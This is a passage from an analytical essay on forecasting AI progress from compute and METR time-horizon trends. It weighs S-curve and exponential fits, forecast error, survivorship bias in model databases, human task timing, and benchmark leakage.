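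OpenAI's trend failed quickly as a forecast. GPT-3 came out in 2020, about two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero, and its compute was within a factor of about two of AlphaGo Zero's. Doubling every 3.4 months would have meant an increase of several hundredfold over that period. Epoch AI's more recent estimates put growth at four to five times a year, a doubling every five to six months, so the trend from the longer window has held up well. There was also reason to expect the slowdown, because a 3.4-month doubling time means more than elevenfold growth a year. Chips were not getting cheaper at anything like that rate, so spending would have had to rise several-fold every year.

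Sevilla and colleagues' data contain a real break around 2010, when deep learning took off and the doubling time for training compute fell from 20 months to six. Fitting a single trend to the longest possible window would have averaged the two growth rates and predicted far too little growth.

### Exponential or S-curve?

All the forecasts so far assume a straight line on a log scale. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models instead:

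h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d the release date, γ the ceiling, and σ the same S-shaped function as before. Growth in hours is fastest at the inflection point, where h is half of γ, and slows after it. Ge and colleagues put that point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote.

The result depends on how error is measured. The curve was fitted by minimising the squared error in minutes, while METR fits its trend to logarithms. If a curve predicts double the true horizon, the squared error is 25 when the true value is 5 minutes and 25,600 when it is 160 minutes, so one miss at 160 minutes counts as much as 1,024 misses at 5 minutes. In logarithms, both misses count equally. GPT-2 has a horizon of about two seconds, so a prediction of one minute is wrong by a factor of 30 but adds less than one squared minute to the total error. The last few models therefore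 determine the curve almost entirely, and the five years before them hardly affect it.

Logarithms suit these data better, because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its size. METR's 95% interval was 1.6 to 7.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. The top of each interval is four to five times the bottom, so an error of a given ratio is about as likely for a short horizon as for a long one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted with different error measures isn't fair, and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

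The paper gives no figure for the ceiling, but it can be estimated. On the tasks it used, the best models on either side of 6 June 2025 were o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109. The ceiling is twice the horizon at that date, or about 200 minutes (nearly three and a half hours). In December 2025, two months before the paper's date, METR had already published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, though that model isn't among the 15 and its error bar included 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and the 27 hours of November 2026 is about eight times the implied ceiling.

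Their second argument holds up better. They model ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, and prove that the product of staggered S-curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving. On this view, extending a straight trendline means assuming further breakthroughs. Their fitted model matched METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's November figures don't show that levelling off, but the point about breakthroughs doesn't depend on when it happens.

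Another reason METR gives for not fitting S-curves yet is that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. Until a slowdown appears, small differences in the data produce wildly different fitted ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, but progress could still be close to a real one.

### Four curves that fit equally well

Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the case for uncertainty more carefully. Moss fitted one statistical model to all the task results, giving each task its own difficulty instead of assuming that tasks of equal length are equally hard. He then tried four paths for ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic that steadily accelerates, a flexible power law, and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four predicted held-out results about equally well.

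The three curves give similar forecasts at first and then diverge. Moss's straight line, which has a doubling time of 4.3 months, reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and the quadratic reaches it ten months earlier, in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029, a gap of about two and a half years. The S-curve almost never reaches either horizon.

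A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019, and that the more strongly curved paths would probably fit the early models badly. Moss refitted the curves with the older models included, and the four scores were even closer together, although no smooth curve fit the 2024 kink well.

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because a few unusually hard tasks lower the success rate at any given length. METR's critics and staff did not settle this. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had counted noise in the estimated human times as real variation in difficulty. By Moss's figures, the correction delays the forecast date of a one-month horizon by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

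### The trillion-pound baby

Gary Marcus has a simpler objection to extending these lines: he calls it the trillion pound baby fallacy. A baby who weighs 8 pounds at birth and 16 pounds at five months would weigh about a trillion pounds at age fifteen if its weight kept doubling every five months. A straight line on a log scale represents exponential growth, which always meets a limit.

This is true, and it rules out very long extrapolations, but we can't use it to predict when growth will stop. We know that babies' growth slows because we have seen it happen in billions of them, and the slowing starts at once. The second doubling of a child's weight takes more than two years, so a log chart of the weight would bend within months. The METR chart shows more than fifteen doublings since GPT-2, and its most recent bend is upwards. Some exponential trends last for decades. Intel's first microprocessor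 had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Apple's M2 Ultra had 134 billion in 2023, which is 26 doublings at two years each. People predicted the end of that trend many times during those years.

A sceptic can make a stronger case by naming what will limit the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that time horizons had started growing faster because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of all computing power, it could grow only as fast as the total, so the post predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Data can count against this prediction because it gives a mechanism and a date.

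### How forecast errors grow

A damped trend is a compromise between a straight line and a ceiling. It keeps the current direction but shrinks the growth a little in each period. In the Makridakis competitions, which have compared forecasting methods on thousands of real data series since the 1980s, damped trends generally beat methods that extended the latest trend unchanged.

Applied to the logarithm of the time horizon, total growth after n months is

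b·(φ + φ² + … + φⁿ)

where b is the current number of doublings a month and φ is slightly less than 1. At 3.6 months per doubling, b is 0.28. If φ is 0.98, growth slows by about a fifth each year and a 2,000-hour horizon takes 30 months instead of 22. If φ is 0.95, growth nearly halves each year and levels off at around 1,000 hours, so the horizon never gets there. Nobody has a good estimate of φ for AI. Most of the competition series came from business and economics, with monthly forecasts of at most 18 months, and a forecaster who damped METR's trend in 2024 would have missed a speed-up. Damping is a sensible default for the later years of a forecast, and weak evidence that a slowdown is near.

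Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, studied how errors grow, using cost data for 53 technologies. They treated each technology's progress as steady exponential improvement plus random shocks. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error in the logarithm is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is how far ahead the forecast goes and m is the length of the data behind it. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having the slope slightly wrong, and it takes over once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

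According to the formula, using data since 2024 instead of 2019 makes the typical error about 15% larger for a forecast 22 months ahead and about 40% larger for one ten years ahead. If there is decent evidence of a break in the trend, the recent data are worth using for dates within a couple of years, because the extra error is small next to the difference between 22 months and 40. For much later dates, the slope is uncertain whichever start date one picks, and the formula leaves out the chance of another break.

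### How have earlier forecasts done?

The original seven-month trend was too slow. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling time of 207 days gives about 13 hours for November 2026, which is half of what METR measured on harder tasks. Steeper forecasts have often been too fast. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. METR's corresponding figure for Opus 4.5, released that November, was 42 minutes.

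In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she decided her forecast was much too low and raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on Planned Obsolescence. The horizon measured in November was 27 hours, close to her original forecast of 24.

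The three doubling times from January can be tested in the same way. Projected a year forward from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, they give about 19 hours (since 2019), 37 hours (since 2023) and 90 hours (since 2024). The actual result, 27 hours, fell between the first two. The comparison is imperfect because the November tasks were harder, and the same models might have scored well above 27 hours on the old ones. METR's 3.6-month doubling time also counts against the forum post's prediction of a slowdown in 2026, though one in 2027 is still possible. But the largest overestimates came from extending the steepest recent stretch, or from assuming that it would get steeper still.

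## Which systems and tasks are missing, and what happens when developers aim at the measure?

A trendline depends on which systems and tasks it includes. Poor choices matter most when they affect one end of the chart more than the other, because they then change the slope.

### How models enter the compute data

The database behind the six-month doubling time for training compute began with Sevilla and colleagues' 123 systems. Epoch AI has since expanded it to more than 3,500 models and flags some as notable. A model is notable if it beat the previous best result on a recognised benchmark, has a paper with over 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, cost over a million dollars to develop, or was historically important.

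Most of these tests depend on success or attention, so a model that disappointed its makers is less likely to be in the data. Citations also take years to accumulate, so a recent model usually has to qualify in another way. An earlier set of rules, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, had no cost test. Adding one reduces survivorship bias because expensive failures can now qualify, but it does little for the early years, when few training runs cost that much.

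To study the largest training runs, Epoch keeps only models that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released. A model doesn't have to be successful to pass this frontier filter. But Epoch has to estimate many of the compute figures, and a model is more likely to make the top ten if its estimate is too high.

Epoch AI grades each record as "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning that the true figure is within a factor of 3, 10 or about 30 of the recorded one, respectively, with 90% confidence. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative record, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. If frontier compute grows 4.8-fold a year, a factor of 30 is more than two years of growth.

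Independent errors of that size mostly cancel out in a fit to dozens of models, but shared errors do not. If outsiders' estimates had drifted from accurate to three times too high over seven years, true growth of 4.1-fold a year would look like 4.8-fold. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took far less compute than outsiders had assumed suggests that shared errors do happen. Where a developer publishes almost nothing, Epoch sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, since the reasoning would be circular.

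Epoch AI dropped the notability rule when it compared compute growth in China with growth elsewhere. Chinese models had qualified less often, so the Chinese trend would have depended on the few that had attracted attention. Epoch started with 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others, took the ten largest in each group at each date, and kept the language and multimodal models released since 2018. That left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China since late 2021 and 4.8-fold a year elsewhere.

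Epoch describes these rates as not very sensitive to the size of the filter. Counting only the largest model at each date changes them to 3.1 and 4.2. Each rate changes modestly, but the difference between them shrinks enough that the ratio between the two frontiers doubles every 2.3 years instead of every 1.4. The choice of filter therefore affects a forecast of China's lag much more than a forecast of China's compute.

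### When developers choose how much to spend

A complete list of models would still leave another selection bias, because developers decide how much compute and data to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines how this affects a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That study used the losses of published models to estimate how fast better algorithms were reducing the resources needed for a given result. In a simplified version that considers only training data, Whitfill writes the true relationship as

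ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β_year·(Y − Y₀) − β·ε

Here L is the loss, D the amount of training data, Y the year, and B and Y₀ are constants. β measures how much extra data helps, and β_year measures how much the loss falls each year with the amount of data held fixed. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β. The last term contains ε, which measures how much better one developer's algorithms are than the average for that year. Outsiders can't observe ε, so the fit leaves it out.

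Leaving out ε biases the estimate of β if ε is correlated with D. The two could be correlated because developers can test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much data to use. If developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data, so the estimate of β is too high and algorithmic progress looks too slow. If good algorithms let a developer outperform competitors with less data, the bias goes the other way. Whitfill finds both cases plausible.

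The bias could be large. Whitfill simulated data with true progress of 45% a year, using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. The estimate fell to 16.5% when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of D was 0.5, and rose to 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how widely ε is assumed to vary. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, but the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, that difference would mean the study overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the study attributes the difference to the scale of the models in its data.

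The bias affects estimates of how much of the fall in losses came from algorithms and how much from resources. It therefore affects forecasts of what would happen if compute stopped growing, which depend on that split, but not forecasts that extend the combined trend.

### Who timed the tasks?

According to Nguyen and Fithian, a typical task in METR's suite has about four human attempts, and METR uses an expert's estimate of the task's length for the 29% of tasks that lack enough valid successes. METR estimates that about 80% of single attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four.

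In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's human times are much too long. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks. It had 286 successful attempts at the 97 tasks that made up most of the original chart, about three per task. It paid by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed, so a slow worker could earn more than a fast one. Most testers were new to the work. On problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the testers.

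An AI attempting one of these problems is also new to the code, so a tester who doesn't know the code is arguably the fairer comparison, though a poor one for a company deciding whether to replace its own engineers. If every human time were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. Witkin replies that the factor probably differs between short and long tasks. Even an expert can't finish a very short task much faster, but might finish a ten-hour task in two hours. A better sample of people would then shorten the times for long tasks most and make the trend shallower.

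Suppose experts have no advantage on two-second tasks and a fivefold advantage at o3's horizon of 110 minutes, with the advantage growing steadily in between. The doubling time since 2019 would rise from 207 days to about 258, or to about 322 with an 18-fold advantage. Growth would still be exponential, but even in the fivefold case, a forecast that starts from o3 would put a one-month horizon, now measured in expert time, in mid-2031 instead of late 2028. This is the most damaging of Witkin's points, although the calculation depends on the gap on METR's own code being typical of long tasks.

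The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler answers some of Witkin's other points. Witkin argued that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in human times, and that this uncertainty must be enormous. Including it widened the intervals for the time horizons by only 14%. The reanalysis also counted failed human attempts. METR leaves these out because, as Kwa explained in a METR note, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone gave up after six hours, the task may well take longer than that, so ignoring failures makes tasks look too short. Counting them raised time horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas Witkin wants them corrected downward.

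If horizons double every four months, an increase of 28 to 47% brings a forecast forward by six to ten weeks. If the error on every task were in the same direction and as large as the usual spread between testers, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the forecast by about five months. The doubling time barely changed in any version.

None of these versions tests Witkin's claim that experts would shorten the long tasks most. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether stronger testers had taken the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If stronger testers did take the harder tasks, METR's times for long tasks would be too short compared with its times for easy ones, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one. This bias would work against the effect Witkin describes, and nobody can tell which is larger without data on the testers' skill.

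Most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempt, so their lengths are estimated. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Random errors also inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. A 30% reduction at the recent end of the trend would lengthen the doubling time since 2023 from 131 days to about 142.

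Changing how the horizon is defined has a much larger effect than any of these corrections. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a success curve to the human testers as well as to the AI, and defines the AI's horizon as the task length at which the two curves cross. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. But when two curves have similar slopes, a small shift in one moves the crossing point a long way. The human curve also depends on the failed attempts that METR distrusts. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving faster than METR's chart shows.

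### Leaked tasks and targeted training

A Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when optimising for a measure weakens it. The crudest form in AI is a leak of test items or their solutions into a model's training data. Witkin traced 35 of the original suite's task families and found that 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions and another 10 of tasks that were public without solutions. METR counted individual tasks in its newer suite and found that a much lower share were public, 34 of 228, or about 15%.

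METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that fall came from removing a few machine-learning tasks in a set called RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never solved.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, because these tasks involve optimisation and Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimisation elsewhere. The lower figure is also well inside METR's 95% interval for the model, which Cotra gave in Planned Obsolescence as 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if leaks explained the whole difference, that would be about three months of progress at four months per doubling.

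Training on similar tasks is harder to detect. In 2025 the leading models' horizons were rising through the range of one to four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. METR has published descriptions of its tasks, and many of those in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs. Critics pointed out that a developer could buy or generate similar problems for training without seeing a test item, and that one or two extra successes would raise the horizon noticeably. A developer could do this without intending to inflate the measure, because developers want their models to be good at such work anyway.

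With so few tasks, luck can also lower a horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but failed all of the roughly six tasks of two to four hours. METR's fitted horizon for it was 59 minutes. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also revised or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored.

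Defenders of the chart reply that 14 tasks can't explain a six-year trend that also appears in other datasets. In a comment on Transformer, the news site that published the essay, Witkin answers that those datasets aren't independent checks, because many of them use guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and developers train hard for all of them. This is a good reason to doubt the recent agreement between benchmarks, but it poorly explains the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which came before METR had published its suite.

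### Work that a program cannot score

A developer can also make real progress that is mostly limited to tasks a program can grade. Kwa notes that any such task can also be used for reinforcement learning. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would therefore have to build more realistic tasks than the ones developers train on, which is hard.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, shows how large the difference can be. It checks each proposed fix by running tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of those, so METR scaled the AI results to that figure.

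After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the share they would accept was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some rejected fixes were badly written, and some broke other code or didn't solve the problem. METR doesn't consider this a fixed limit on ability, because each AI had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review.

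The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. The acceptance rate rose more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR used only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the benchmark score. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

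For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

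Models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and the best models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". That bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff. Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

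### Does optimisation bend the trend?

Developers' growing use of reinforcement learning since 2024 probably made METR's trend steeper, and the gain is real for software tasks with clear tests. It is less clear how much of the gain carries over to other work. The trendline for other work would run parallel to the benchmark's if that work benefits in proportion, but the two would diverge if reinforcement learning mainly helps with work that a program can score.

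Naam's gap of about five doublings between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal ones fits either case. If the gap has always been this large, horizons on real work double as fast as those on benchmarks. If the whole gap opened after the start of 2024, benchmark horizons doubled eight times by September 2026, at four months per doubling, while horizons on real work would have doubled only three times, or about once every 11 months.

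The limited evidence available points away from that extreme. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test, and found that AI had improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner tasks. Witkin thinks the headline should have been the results for the messier half, on which no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Maintainers' acceptance of AI-written fixes also rose, though more slowly than the test scores.

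Both series end in 2025, and neither is precise enough to rule out a moderate difference in growth rates. If benchmark horizons doubled every four months and horizons on real work doubled every six months, the gap would grow by another factor of eight in three years.
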